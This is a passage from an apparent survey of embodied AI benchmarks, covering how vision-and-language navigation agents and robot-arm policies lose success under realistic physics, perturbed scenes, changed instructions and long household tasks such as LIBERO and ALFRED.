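Zhu and colleagues also altered the scenes by covering objects and mirroring the photographs. They found that indoor agents use objects farther away as well as those right beside them. But the researchers doubt that the agents reliably match an object word to the right thing in the picture.

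A model can also rely on direction words without using them accurately. Guhur and colleagues gave Airbert a route through a building it had not seen, along with the correct directions and ten altered versions. Airbert picked the correct version 66.6% of the time when the alterations replaced object words, but 49.8% of the time when they swapped left and right. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time in either test.

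### From jumps between points to robots with bodies

Most recent work uses R2R-CE, where CE stands for "continuous environments". The agent now moves in small steps, typically a quarter of a metre forward or a 15-degree turn, instead of jumping between fixed points, and it can bump into furniture. But the simulated body is still idealised and never trips.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, moved the R2R buildings into a simulator with realistic physics and used humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots. Success fell by 34% in relative terms, so an agent that had scored 50% would score about 33%. Robots fell over or got stuck. Agents were also sensitive to the height of the camera, and those that used only colour images did much worse in dim light than those that also measured depth. The test was easier than it could have been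 because the researchers left out every route with stairs, which the walking controllers could not reliably climb.

A robot's movement can also degrade its camera images. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) added disturbances to the images given to StreamVLN, a trained navigation policy. Its success rate fell from 57.0% to 35.3% with motion blur and to 20.1% when the viewpoint swayed. Changes in lighting or camera height had a smaller effect, typically about 10%. Their own system scores 81.1% on R2R-CE, but it also receives a marker showing where the target is, so its score isn't comparable with those of systems given only directions.

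Success rates drop most when models move from simulation to real buildings. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of a physical robot in ten real scenes. One model that converts colour images directly into movements succeeded 61% of the time in simulation and 22% in the real scenes. A system that picks a point to walk to and leaves the walking to a separate controller succeeded 51% of the time in the real scenes. The best scores in simulated unseen buildings exceed 85%.

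Some of these failures have little to do with understanding directions. For example, a robot that falls over on the way to the kitchen may have correctly located the kitchen. The system with a separate controller performed better, which is consistent with this explanation, though the two systems probably differ in other ways too.

### What happens when the robot hits a wall

Simulators also need a rule for collisions. A permissive rule cancels the part of the agent's movement that goes into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it, so an agent that hits a wall at a 30-degree angle still gets 87% of its step ($\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$). A strict rule blocks the movement.

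He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, published in October, ran three trained policies on the same unseen R2R routes under both rules:

| Policy | Success, permissive | Success, strict | Contacts per 100 steps, permissive | Contacts per 100 steps, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 57.1% | 30.3% | 23 | 68 |
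| JanusVLN | 58.0% | 24.8% | 25 | 78 |
| DualVLN | 65.3% | 51.5% | 9 | 34 |

Permissive scores therefore include runs in which the agent got past obstacles with moves that a solid wall would have stopped. The choice of rule also changes the ranking. JanusVLN scores slightly higher than StreamVLN under the permissive rule but clearly lower under the strict one.

Moving forward requires free space ahead, just as cutting a potato requires a sharp knife. An agent trained in a simulator that lets it slide along walls has little reason to learn this precondition. Under the strict rule, two of the policies were touching something in more than two thirds of their steps, which suggests that these policies had not learned it.

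He and colleagues warn against attributing the whole drop to false success. A blocked move changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so one contact can ruin an otherwise good run. Earlier systems were developed under permissive rules, so the strict rule is itself a distribution shift for them. The strict rule also simplifies reality, since real robots sometimes slip along a surface or recover from a bump.

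They then trained DualVLN's movement component with feedback from strict contact. Contacts fell from 34 to 13 per 100 steps, but success rose only from 51.5% to 53.6%, far below the 65.3% under permissive contact. On a real four-legged robot, the share of runs that reached the goal without touching anything rose from 80% to 95% in a hallway and from 30% to 45% between rooms. Each gain amounts to three runs out of 20.

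### General models with no navigation training

All the policies in that comparison had trained for navigation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested general models instead in *Embodied Agents Take Control* (first posted July 2026, later revised). They gave each of fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba the directions and two tools, one that returns a single picture of the view ahead and one that carries out a series of steps and turns. The models had no map, depth measurements or collision signal, and they decided for themselves when to look, move and stop.

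| System | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 42% |
| Best published trained policy | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| One human tester | 94% | 83% |

The general models were tested on 100 routes per benchmark, while the trained policies' scores come from the full validation sets. With 100 routes, a score of 83% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The R2R-CE results support the claim that general models rival the specialised policies, but don't firmly show that they are better. The human figures come from one person, so GPT-6 Astra's 89% doesn't show that it navigates better than people in general.

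These scores did not come from the trick behind the survey's 78%. Fable 5.1 had an SPL of 0.71, so it usually reached the goal by a fairly direct route. GPT-5.5 scored 46.0% and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 75.0% with the same tools, so the improvement is hard to attribute to anything but the model.

When a trained tool proposed places to walk to, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B rose from 5% to 43%, while the strongest models barely changed. The small model apparently understood many directions but couldn't turn them into steps. The tool also uses a panoramic view, which may account for part of the gain. Zhou and colleagues also placed the models inside two older systems that prescribe when the model looks, plans and moves. GPT-5.5 improved to 49% and 54%, but Opus 5.5 fell to 65% and 69%, evidently because a fixed procedure helps a weaker model but hinders a stronger one.

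With the walking tool as an option and software that builds a map from depth images, Opus 5.5 reached 88%.

The meaning of "unseen" is less clear for such models, because R2R has been public since 2017 and Zhou and colleagues could not check whether the companies had trained their models on it. The models are zero-shot in the sense that the researchers gave them no navigation training. The results from He and colleagues do not show how these models would perform under strict collisions, because they tested only specialised policies.

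Zhou and colleagues also examined 44 failures by Opus 5.5 on the two benchmarks, with a model's help and no independent human check. The agent chose a wrong target or route in 15 cases, stopped in the wrong place in another 15, and did not finish searching in seven. The other seven ended with blocked movement or similar trouble. Most of these failures therefore concern matching the directions to the scene, the ability the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

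Trials on a four-legged robot revealed other problems. The researchers ran the same set-up in 31 hand-designed episodes. The agent could follow conditional instructions, complete some return trips and pick out a person by their white shoes. But it sometimes turned too early in a doorway and wedged the robot's hindquarters, which extend behind the camera, against the frame. The agent had no sensor for the position of its body. The movement tool also reported the turn requested rather than the turn made, so after an incomplete turn the agent could continue in the wrong direction.

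Better feedback might fix both faults, and neither fault shows that the model misunderstood the directions. But the trials can't show how reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues describe them as qualitative, the robot never picked anything up, and the researchers did not test whether it could keep working over a longer period without rescue.

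## Robot policies that score 97% on LIBERO and fail when the task changes

Unlike a navigation agent, a robot arm changes the things around it by opening drawers, moving bowls and turning on stoves. Its tests therefore come closer to covering the preconditions and effects that Sampat and colleagues listed for cutting a potato. Developers of robot policies rely most on a test called LIBERO. The best policies now succeed in about 97% of attempts on it, but some of them fail every time when the bowl is in a different place or the instruction names another object.

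### Forty tasks, tested in the scenes used for training

LIBERO simulates a tabletop arm with a gripper. It has 40 household tasks in four suites of ten.

| Suite | What distinguishes its ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the target stands among a fixed set of objects |
| Object | Which object the robot should pick up |
| Goal | What the robot should do, in one arrangement of objects that all ten tasks share |
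| Long | Longer jobs with several steps |

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, which are recordings of the arm doing it correctly. A full test usually has 50 attempts per task, or 2,000 in all. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts the paper calls almost invisible to the human eye, so LIBERO used in this way tests only in-distribution performance.

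### Why 97% no longer separates policies

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which introduces a set of stress tests called BeTTER, also compares three versions of one policy on ordinary benchmarks. All three trained on each benchmark's own demonstrations and differed only in their pre-training, the broader training that comes first. One had no pre-training, one had trained on a large collection of robot recordings, and one on robot recordings together with image-and-text data.

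They tested all three on LIBERO and on CALVIN, another simulated tabletop. In CALVIN the robot receives up to five instructions in a row, and the sequence ends at the first failure. In the version they used, policies are trained in three settings and tested in a fourth.

| Pre-training | LIBERO | CALVIN, first task | CALVIN, all five tasks | CALVIN, average completed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
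| None | 97.4% | 89.9% | 58.7% | 3.669 |
| Robot recordings | 96.25% | 93.1% | 62.7% | 3.860 |
| Robot recordings and image-text data | 97.2% | 93.5% | 71.1% | 4.086 |

The version without pre-training scored highest on LIBERO, but its lead over the third version is only 0.2 points, or four more successes in 2,000 attempts. That is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.75 points either way for a score near 97%. The true uncertainty is larger still, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

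More attempts would shrink the error, but the scores still would not distinguish a policy that has memorised 40 movements from one that finds the objects and works out how to reach them. Both succeed as long as everything stands where it stood in training. Any difference between their scores comes from the last 3%, which may depend on a slipping grip or an awkward starting position. A test is *saturated* when nearly every policy succeeds on it, so that its scores can no longer show which policy is better.

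CALVIN does separate the three versions, although part of the difference comes from its scoring. The third version beat the first by only 3.6 points on the first task of a chain. If every task were equally reliable and errors were independent, the two would complete all five tasks in

$$0.899^5 \approx 58.7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.935^5 \approx 71.5\%$$

of chains, almost exactly the measured figures. So the chain magnifies a modest difference in reliability. The paper attributes the advantage to image-and-text training, which it thinks preserves the model's grasp of what is in the picture. That is plausible, but the third version also trained on more varied data, and the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

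### Moving the bowl or naming another object

Zhou and colleagues describe a robot task as a list of five things:

$$\tau = (\ell, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E}, p_0, G).$$

These are the instruction $\ell$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$, the surroundings $\mathcal{E}$, the range of starting positions $p_0$, and the goal $G$, which decides whether an attempt counts as a success. An ordinary LIBERO test changes only $p_0$, and only slightly. LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes, of five kinds:

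| Change | Example | What a competent robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | The red cup is now blue | The same as before |
| Position of objects | The cup stands elsewhere relative to the plate | Reach for a different place |
| Wording | "Grab the bottle" for "pick up the bottle" | The same as before |
| Task | "Pick up the bowl" for "pick up the bottle" | Something else |
| Surroundings | A different workspace | The same as before |

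The changed tasks use only objects and actions that occur in the training data. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open policy from 2024, and two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. All three had scored above 90% on the original benchmark.

OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0.0% when objects moved and when the task changed, and the paper's headline result comes from these two changes. New colours and new wording had little effect on scores. On the Goal suite, for example, OpenVLA mostly stayed above 80% with both. The effect of new surroundings varied, with π0 dropping to zero on some Goal tasks and keeping 98% on another.

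π0.5 did better when objects moved, with 38% on the Goal suite. That figure is an average of extremes. The policy scored between 88% and 98% on three of the ten tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and zero on five others, such as putting the bowl on the plate. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on the same three tasks, so replaying the movement from training was evidently not enough there, and π0.5 must have adjusted to the new positions. On changed tasks in the same suite it scored between 0% and 4% on nearly every task.

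Zhou and colleagues also replaced the target with an unrelated object, removed it altogether, or turned the instruction into meaningless text. In the runs they present, the arm followed nearly the same path every time and still tried to grasp. They conclude that high LIBERO scores reflect rote memorisation. The sample paths are illustrations and don't show how often this happens, but the success rates of zero support the same conclusion, since a policy that looked for the bowl would sometimes find it.

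### Seven changes that leave the task alone

Also in October 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change that leave the robot's job the same. The table shows success rates for π0, UniVLA and two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA. One version has a second camera on the robot's wrist.

| Change | π0 | UniVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
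|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera position and angle | 15.8% | 4.3% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 50.3% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Wording | 61.0% | 71.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 59.1% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background | 78.5% | 80.0% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 25.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 34.3% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

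The fall from 95% to below 30% in the paper's summary is from the worst cases, which mostly involve a moved camera or a new starting pose. Seven of the ten policies dropped below 30% on at least one kind of change, but OpenVLA-OFT with its wrist camera stayed at or above 30% on all of them.

The wrist camera explains much of the policy's resilience to changes in the outside camera's position. It moves with the hand, so its close view of the bowl stays the same when the outside camera moves. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell nearly to zero, so the policies do rely on visual input, whether or not they use their instructions.

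π0 scored 70.4% here with a changed layout and 0% with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO. The two tests ask for different things. LIBERO-Plus counts extra objects on the table as a change of layout, and several policies, π0 among them, lost little from those. They lost much more when the target itself moved. LIBERO-PRO moves objects so that the trained path can no longer work. A figure for "robustness to layout" therefore means little without the distances.

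Rewording the instruction lowered the ten policies' success rates by 25.3 points on average, a smaller drop than for any other change except a new background. To test whether this meant the policies understood many phrasings, Fei and colleagues kept the scene and changed the target. A robot that had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, for example, was told to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the soup.

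This minimal pair rules out the more favorable explanation. But the paper's claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong. A policy that ignored instructions completely would lose nothing from a rewording, while the original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points. Unfamiliar wording can evidently disrupt a policy even if it makes poor use of the instructions it was trained on.

### When the scene gives away the instruction

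A policy learns to imitate demonstrations, and it has reason to use the words only if they help with that. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, work out how much they help. Let $a$ be the action, $v$ the camera view and $\ell$ the instruction. $H$ stands for uncertainty (entropy), measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The instruction is worth the uncertainty about the action that it removes, once the view has removed what it can:

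$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell).$$

Information of this kind is symmetrical. The instruction reveals exactly as much about the action as the action reveals about the instruction, so

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The last step holds because the uncertainty subtracted cannot be negative, and it gives the limit by which Lian and colleagues explained their policy's shortcut. Now suppose that the view nearly settles the instruction, leaving an uncertainty of at most some small number $\epsilon$. Putting the two lines together gives

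$$H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(a \mid v) \;\le\; H(a \mid v, \ell) + \epsilon.$$

The left-hand term is the lowest training loss any policy can reach with the instruction, and the middle term is the lowest any policy can reach without it. The two differ by at most $\epsilon$, so a policy that doesn't use the instruction can reach almost as low a training loss as the best policy that does.

Take 100 demonstrations that all begin with the same view of a closed drawer and a bowl. In 99 of them the instruction is "open the drawer", and in one it is "put the bowl on the cabinet". The uncertainty about the instruction is

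$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

If opening the drawer is the correct task 99 times out of 100 in a scene, a policy that always opens it is right 99% of the time, and reading the instruction could give it at most 0.08 bits of information about the task. If ten instructions were equally common in that scene, as in LIBERO's Goal suite, the uncertainty would be $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and a policy that ignored the instructions would be right one time in ten.

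Even there, the instruction matters less during training than 3.3 bits suggests. Each demonstration pairs a single instruction with many camera frames. Once the arm is halfway to the drawer, the frame shows which task is under way, so the instruction adds almost no information from then on.

### What policies do without instructions

Lian and colleagues hid the instructions on a second benchmark, RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen in which a humanoid robot does 24 tabletop tasks. The policy without instructions scored nearly as well as the ordinary version. The table shows this result alongside their full LIBERO results.

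| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The policy that never received an instruction averaged 71.4% across the four LIBERO suites. On the Goal suite, it scored 9.8%, about what guessing among ten tasks would give.

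The right-hand column shows that a policy that could do without words may still use them. The ordinary version scored 97.4% on Goal, which it can only have done by using the instruction. But it may have learned little from the words. With ten sentences and ten movements, each sentence can serve as a label for one movement. A policy that learned only these labels would do well on the ten original tasks and fail when instructed to do an eleventh, as π0.5 did on LIBERO-PRO.

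Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions at test time and report a marked drop only on the Long suite, which does not fit the other results. Without an instruction, a policy cannot tell which of the ten Goal tasks it should do, unless the starting scenes contain some clue to the task. The figures from Lian and colleagues are therefore easier to believe on this point.

An experiment by Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, supports the same account, although they ran it for another purpose. Their policy has two parts. A planner uses the instruction and the images to produce rough directions of movement, and a second part turns these into exact movements using the images but not the instruction. The instruction can therefore affect the exact movements only through the rough directions. When Wei and colleagues allowed only two levels per direction instead of ten, success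 barely changed on Spatial (98.6% to 97.0%) and Object (99.4% to 98.6%). It fell from 92.8% to 81.8% on Long, and from 98.0% to 38.6% on Goal. They attribute the overall decline to the planner's poorer guidance, which is surely right, but the images alone made up for that guidance on Spatial and Object and could not on Goal.

Policies can also learn this shortcut from more varied data and then fail in a new environment. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on two large collections of real robot recordings, again with the instructions hidden. Its training loss was 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. They call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary policy of the same type scored 55.2%.

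### Policies that resist the shortcut

The inequality shows that a policy loses little by ignoring the instruction, but it doesn't show that the policy will do so. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends towards the solution that ignores the instruction because it is simpler, and that a randomly initialized movement component is especially prone to this.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) filmed two LIBERO Spatial tasks, each from its own camera angle, so that in training the angle alone identified the task. At test time they swapped the angles, showing the first task from the second task's angle. They found that whether a policy did the task it was asked for or the one it had seen from that angle in training depended heavily on the model.

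π0 and π0.5 both took the shortcut to some degree. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never did. Gerigk and colleagues then replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA and kept the rest of the design. This generally made matters worse, most of all with PaliGemma, the model that π0 uses. Another replacement, Qwen2.5-VL, had the best average on ordinary vision-language benchmarks but gave a policy that often followed the camera angle and seldom succeeded. So the choice of model matters a great deal even with identical data, and a high benchmark score is no guide to making it.

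They also traced the shortcut through the layers of three policies by blocking one source of information at a time. In the early layers, the images shifted the planned action towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In the policies prone to the shortcut, the instruction's effect was weak or even in the wrong direction.

The proposed remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the images alone. The image-processing part of the policy is trained to make the classifier fail. This keeps changing the visual clue to the task, so the instruction becomes the more reliable source. In simulation and on real robots, task scrubbing made policies more robust and often removed the shortcut entirely. However, a policy can avoid the shortcut and still fail at the task. A version of SmolVLA whose movement component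 had not been pretrained also avoided the shortcut, but in some cases it never completed the requested task.

### Scores near 80% in 2026

Robustness to the LIBERO-Plus changes has improved. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the best earlier policy without extra training was OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 69.6%. Libra-VLA, published in April 2026, reached 79.5% without large-scale pre-training on robot data. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues) reported 80.03% for ABot-M0, which was trained only on the original LIBERO tasks for this test.

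| Change | Libra-VLA | ABot-M0 | Libra-VLA after training on such changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 97.2% | 96.75% | not reported |
| Camera position and angle | 68.9% | 65.7% | 94.5% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 48.8% | 60.8% | 41.8% |
| Wording | 92.7% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Lighting | 97.9% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Background | 93.4% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Image noise | 86.3% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
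| Layout of objects | 77.5% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
| Average over all changes | 79.5% | 80.0% | 82.3% |

Changes in lighting and background now barely affect these two policies, but changes in the camera and starting pose still cause the most difficulty. Extra training on the kinds of change LIBERO-Plus tests almost solved the camera problem for Libra-VLA but made it slightly worse at handling new starting poses and new wording, so its average rose by only 2.8 points.

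Policies may struggle with changed starting poses more because of how they represent movement than because of what they have learned about tasks. Xu and colleagues list one policy, X-VLA, at 89.7% with changed starting poses and only 23.4% with a moved camera. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, while many other policies output a small step from the hand's current position. A target position stays correct even when the hand starts somewhere unusual. X-VLA also differs from the other policies in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

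### Loose cameras, slow signals and worn grippers

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 cover faults that LIBERO-Plus leaves out. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every task fixed and alters the robot's hardware and set-up in 11 ways, each at five strengths. It rotates or moves the cameras, lets the calibration between camera and arm drift, makes the arm respond too strongly or too weakly, changes the control rate, and wears down the gripper's pads. Eight policies ran on all four suites, with 500 attempts for each combination of suite, fault and strength.

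| Strength of the fault | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 50.9% |

A stress test like this is fair only if the task remains possible. Cui and colleagues checked that every condition had been solved by either one of the policies or a controller that knew about the fault. They also checked that the goal stayed in view when a camera moved.

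Success depended heavily on the kind of fault. At the middle strength, moving the outside camera cut average success to 44.8%, while errors in the arm position reported to the policy had no effect. Training on varied images helped only against faults that show up in images. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 78.7% with LIBERO-Plus training and 59.0% without it. With a rotated calibration, which leaves the image unchanged but sends the hand off at an angle, it scored 66.3% with the training and 67.3% without it.

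In November, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, including blurred or partly covered images, misleading text in the instruction, missing sensor data and delayed commands. Success rates fell from 79.0–97.0% to 39.7–62.7%.

The order of the policies also changed. Without disturbances, AVA-VLA scored 95.0% and CogACT 94.0%, a difference of only two attempts out of 200. With disturbances, CogACT led by 58.3% to 49.7% over 13,200 attempts each, so the two policies could be ranked from the stress test but not from the original one.

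Misleading text affected the policies most unevenly. Even at the mildest setting, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2% of their normal success, while the other five policies kept between 60% and 73%. This is further evidence that OpenVLA-OFT responds to its instructions, even though it can overlook a changed target but fail when the instruction contains extra text.

The two benchmarks gave conflicting results for errors in the reported hand position. Chen and colleagues found that these errors cut success to 39% of its normal level on average. Cui and colleagues found no loss, and OpenVLA-OFT kept its 97.0% on the Spatial suite even when they corrupted the position completely. Both teams tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, but they may have used different sizes of error or different software to connect the policies to the simulator.

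The smaller losses in LIBERO-MOR are also odd. Its least harmful disturbance, a spare object on the table, still reduced success by an average of 22% relative to normal, though Fei and colleagues had found that extra objects hardly affected several policies. Motion blur reduced the success of another policy, TBD-VLA, by about a third, whether the blur was mild or severe. When a loss does not grow with its supposed cause, part of it may come from the way the test was run.

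### Which changes bear on understanding an action

These results are all reported as robustness, but they concern different abilities. A new tablecloth, a dimmer lamp or a loose camera changes what the robot sees or how its arm responds, while opening the drawer remains the same action, with the same requirements and result. A robot that fails when the camera shifts may be like a driver wearing someone else's glasses. The failure matters to anyone who wants to use the robot, but it is weak evidence of what the robot has learned about drawers.

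Passing LIBERO-Plus is also weak evidence that a policy understands the task. Apart from moved targets and new starting poses, its changes are invariance tests, in which the correct behavior stays the same, and this favors a policy with one fixed habit per scene. Libra-VLA's 92.7% on reworded instructions could come from understanding language well or from making little use of the instructions.

Moved objects and changed tasks are more informative because the right behaviour changes with them. Picking up a bowl requires the hand to be where the bowl is, and a policy that reaches for the old place has missed a precondition of the action. As Xu and colleagues put it, copying a training movement fails under both of these changes. Their LIBERO-PRO results, averaged here over the four suites, show how far policies have come:

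| Policy | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce, from Lian and colleagues | 7% | 21% |
| APT, best version | 27% | 28% |

During training, LangForce rewards a policy for actions from which the instruction can be inferred. This made the policy better at following new instructions but worse at handling new positions. Xu and colleagues suspect that it came to rely on language at the expense of vision. Their method, APT, first trains the movement component on images and actions alone, so that it learns which movements a scene allows, and then adds the instructions. APT improved performance on both new instructions and new positions. It scores 96.1% on the original LIBERO and 71.6% on LIBERO-Plus, a drop of about 25 points under changes that mostly affect appearance and set-up. Its score falls by roughly 70 points under the LIBERO-PRO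 changes that call for different behaviour.

LIBERO's training data are partly responsible for these failures. The demonstrations never show the bowl in a second place, and in most scenes the target object never changes, so a policy has little chance to learn to handle such changes. Xu and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this flaw, with training data consisting of 10,000 pick-and-place demonstrations in 500 simulated scenes. Each scene contains four objects, and the instruction names one of them at random, so a policy cannot infer the target from the view alone. π0.5, which scored 1% on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, succeeded in 84% of attempts on this test, and in 70% with kinds of objects that were absent from the training scenes. APT scored 98% and 84%. On a real robot with only 30 demonstrations per task, APT succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in 11.

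These are real gains in carrying a skill over to new objects. However, the action is always the same, as it is in most of LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, where the robot picks up a bowl instead of a bottle. Such tests show whether a policy can match a noun to the right object. To learn whether it also connects a verb with the right change, testers would have to keep the object and change the action, for instance by asking the policy to close a drawer that it has only seen being opened.

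## Longer tasks and new combinations of known steps

Most household jobs take several steps. Sampat and colleagues suggested in their survey that models might understand separate actions but be unable to reason about how they relate. Researchers have tested this by giving models long tasks, and by asking for familiar steps in an order absent from the training data.

### Seven kinds of chore in 120 rooms

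*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used test of long household tasks. An agent in a simulated home receives a goal and step-by-step directions, and sees only what is in front of it. To put a hot potato slice on the counter, for example, it has to find a knife, slice a potato, heat a slice in the microwave and put that slice on a counter. At each moment it picks one of 13 actions, such as moving ahead, opening or slicing, and marks in its camera image any object the action applies to. The attempt succeeds only if every part of the goal holds at the end, so a cold slice on the counter is a failure. Some mistakes can't be undone, so an agent that slices the only apple in the kitchen can no longer deliver a whole one.

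Crowd workers wrote 25,743 sets of instructions for the dataset's 8,055 demonstrations, which average 50 actions each. Each task belongs to one of seven types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The training data cover 108 rooms, and the unseen test uses eight others.

At release, the best model completed 4.0% of the tasks in seen rooms and 0.4% in unseen ones. Five people using the same controls completed 91 of 100 tasks in unseen rooms.

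Shridhar and colleagues also tested single steps by moving the agent through a demonstration up to a certain point and letting the model do the next step. In unseen rooms, the model scored 89% on heating and 92% on cooling, but only 22% on walking to the right place and 21% on picking things up. These scores also penalise detours. The high scores are less impressive because a model that received no instructions still scored 86% on heating and 75% on cooling. Microwaves look much alike, and heating a potato takes the same actions as heating a mug.

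The average success rate over the eight kinds of step was 46%, and a task has 7.5 steps on average. Compounding error alone would bring success on whole tasks down to roughly $0.46^{7.5} \approx 0.3\%$, close to the measured 0.4%. This estimate is rough because some steps are much more common than others, but it means the model's failure on whole tasks is no evidence of a separate problem with combining steps.

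### From 0.4% to 61% in unseen rooms

By 2022, the best score that Sampat and colleagues could find for unseen rooms was 34.0%. Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ESCAPE*, report 60.8%, which is among the best published results. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) planned to close its leaderboards to new entries in May 2025, so recent scores come from the papers themselves. The systems in this table all received the step-by-step directions:

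| System | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Model at release | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Episodic Transformer | 38.4% | 8.6% |
| Prompter | 51.2% | 45.3% |
| ESCAPE (2026) | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| People | not tested | 91% |

The Episodic Transformer maps images directly to actions, and its success rate fell by more than three quarters in new rooms. *Acting with Language* (Shridhar, 2023) reviews three years of entries and finds that most of the strong ones used older robotics techniques instead. They built an explicit map of the room and split the task into subtasks before acting. ESCAPE also keeps a map, and when Qian and colleagues removed the component that retrieves and updates it, the success rate in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%.

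The best systems now perform only slightly worse in new rooms, but ESCAPE still scores about 30 points below people. Its score of 60.8% is weaker evidence of an ability to combine steps than the length of the tasks suggests. Qian and colleagues took the module that turns an instruction into subtasks from an earlier system, FILM. *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes planners of this kind as producing fixed action templates. Since the test tasks belong to the same seven types as the training tasks, a planner can do well without working out a new order of steps. The simulator also carries out the physical part of each action, so an agent that selects "pick up" and marks the apple never has to grasp it.

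Fixed templates fail when a step has a precondition that the template leaves out. In one example from Gong and colleagues, an agent that has to chill a tomato and put it in the microwave keeps pushing the tomato against the closed door. Their system uses a language model to review the plan and add the missing step of opening the microwave. This review raised success in unseen rooms from 44.7% to 47.6%.

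*AtomTree* (2026), published in October, relies on a general language model, DeepSeek-V3, to break up the task. With no training on ALFRED and only the goal to go by, it completed 39.9% of tasks in seen rooms and 41.2% in unseen ones. ESCAPE scored 56.0% in unseen rooms under the same condition. The researchers also added AtomTree's components one at a time and measured success in unseen validation rooms:

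| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| The language model picks one action at a time | 14.0% |
| It can also split a goal into smaller goals | 24.7% |
| It also receives a record of objects found and steps completed | 40.2% |
| It also revises the plan after a failure | 42.4% |

The record of completed steps made the largest difference. Without it, a planner that had just washed a lettuce and had to "put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator" could start washing it again. The 2019 model made a similar mistake, heating the same egg several times. DeepSeek-V3 surely encodes the fact that a lettuce needs washing only once, but that doesn't help if the model can't determine whether the lettuce has been washed.

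### Keeping every movement familiar

ALFRED does not test new orders of steps, and failures in long tasks can have many causes. A robot that fails to pack the fries may have misunderstood the order, or it may have dropped them. BeTTER, the set of stress tests in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, is meant to separate these causes through what the paper calls kinematic isolation. The testers change what the robot should do but use only objects, places and movements that occurred in training. If the arm has often grasped something at a certain spot, a failure to go there is more likely to be a wrong choice than a lack of skill. The same inference is not safe when a bowl is moved in LIBERO-PRO, because the robot may then need a reach that it never practised.

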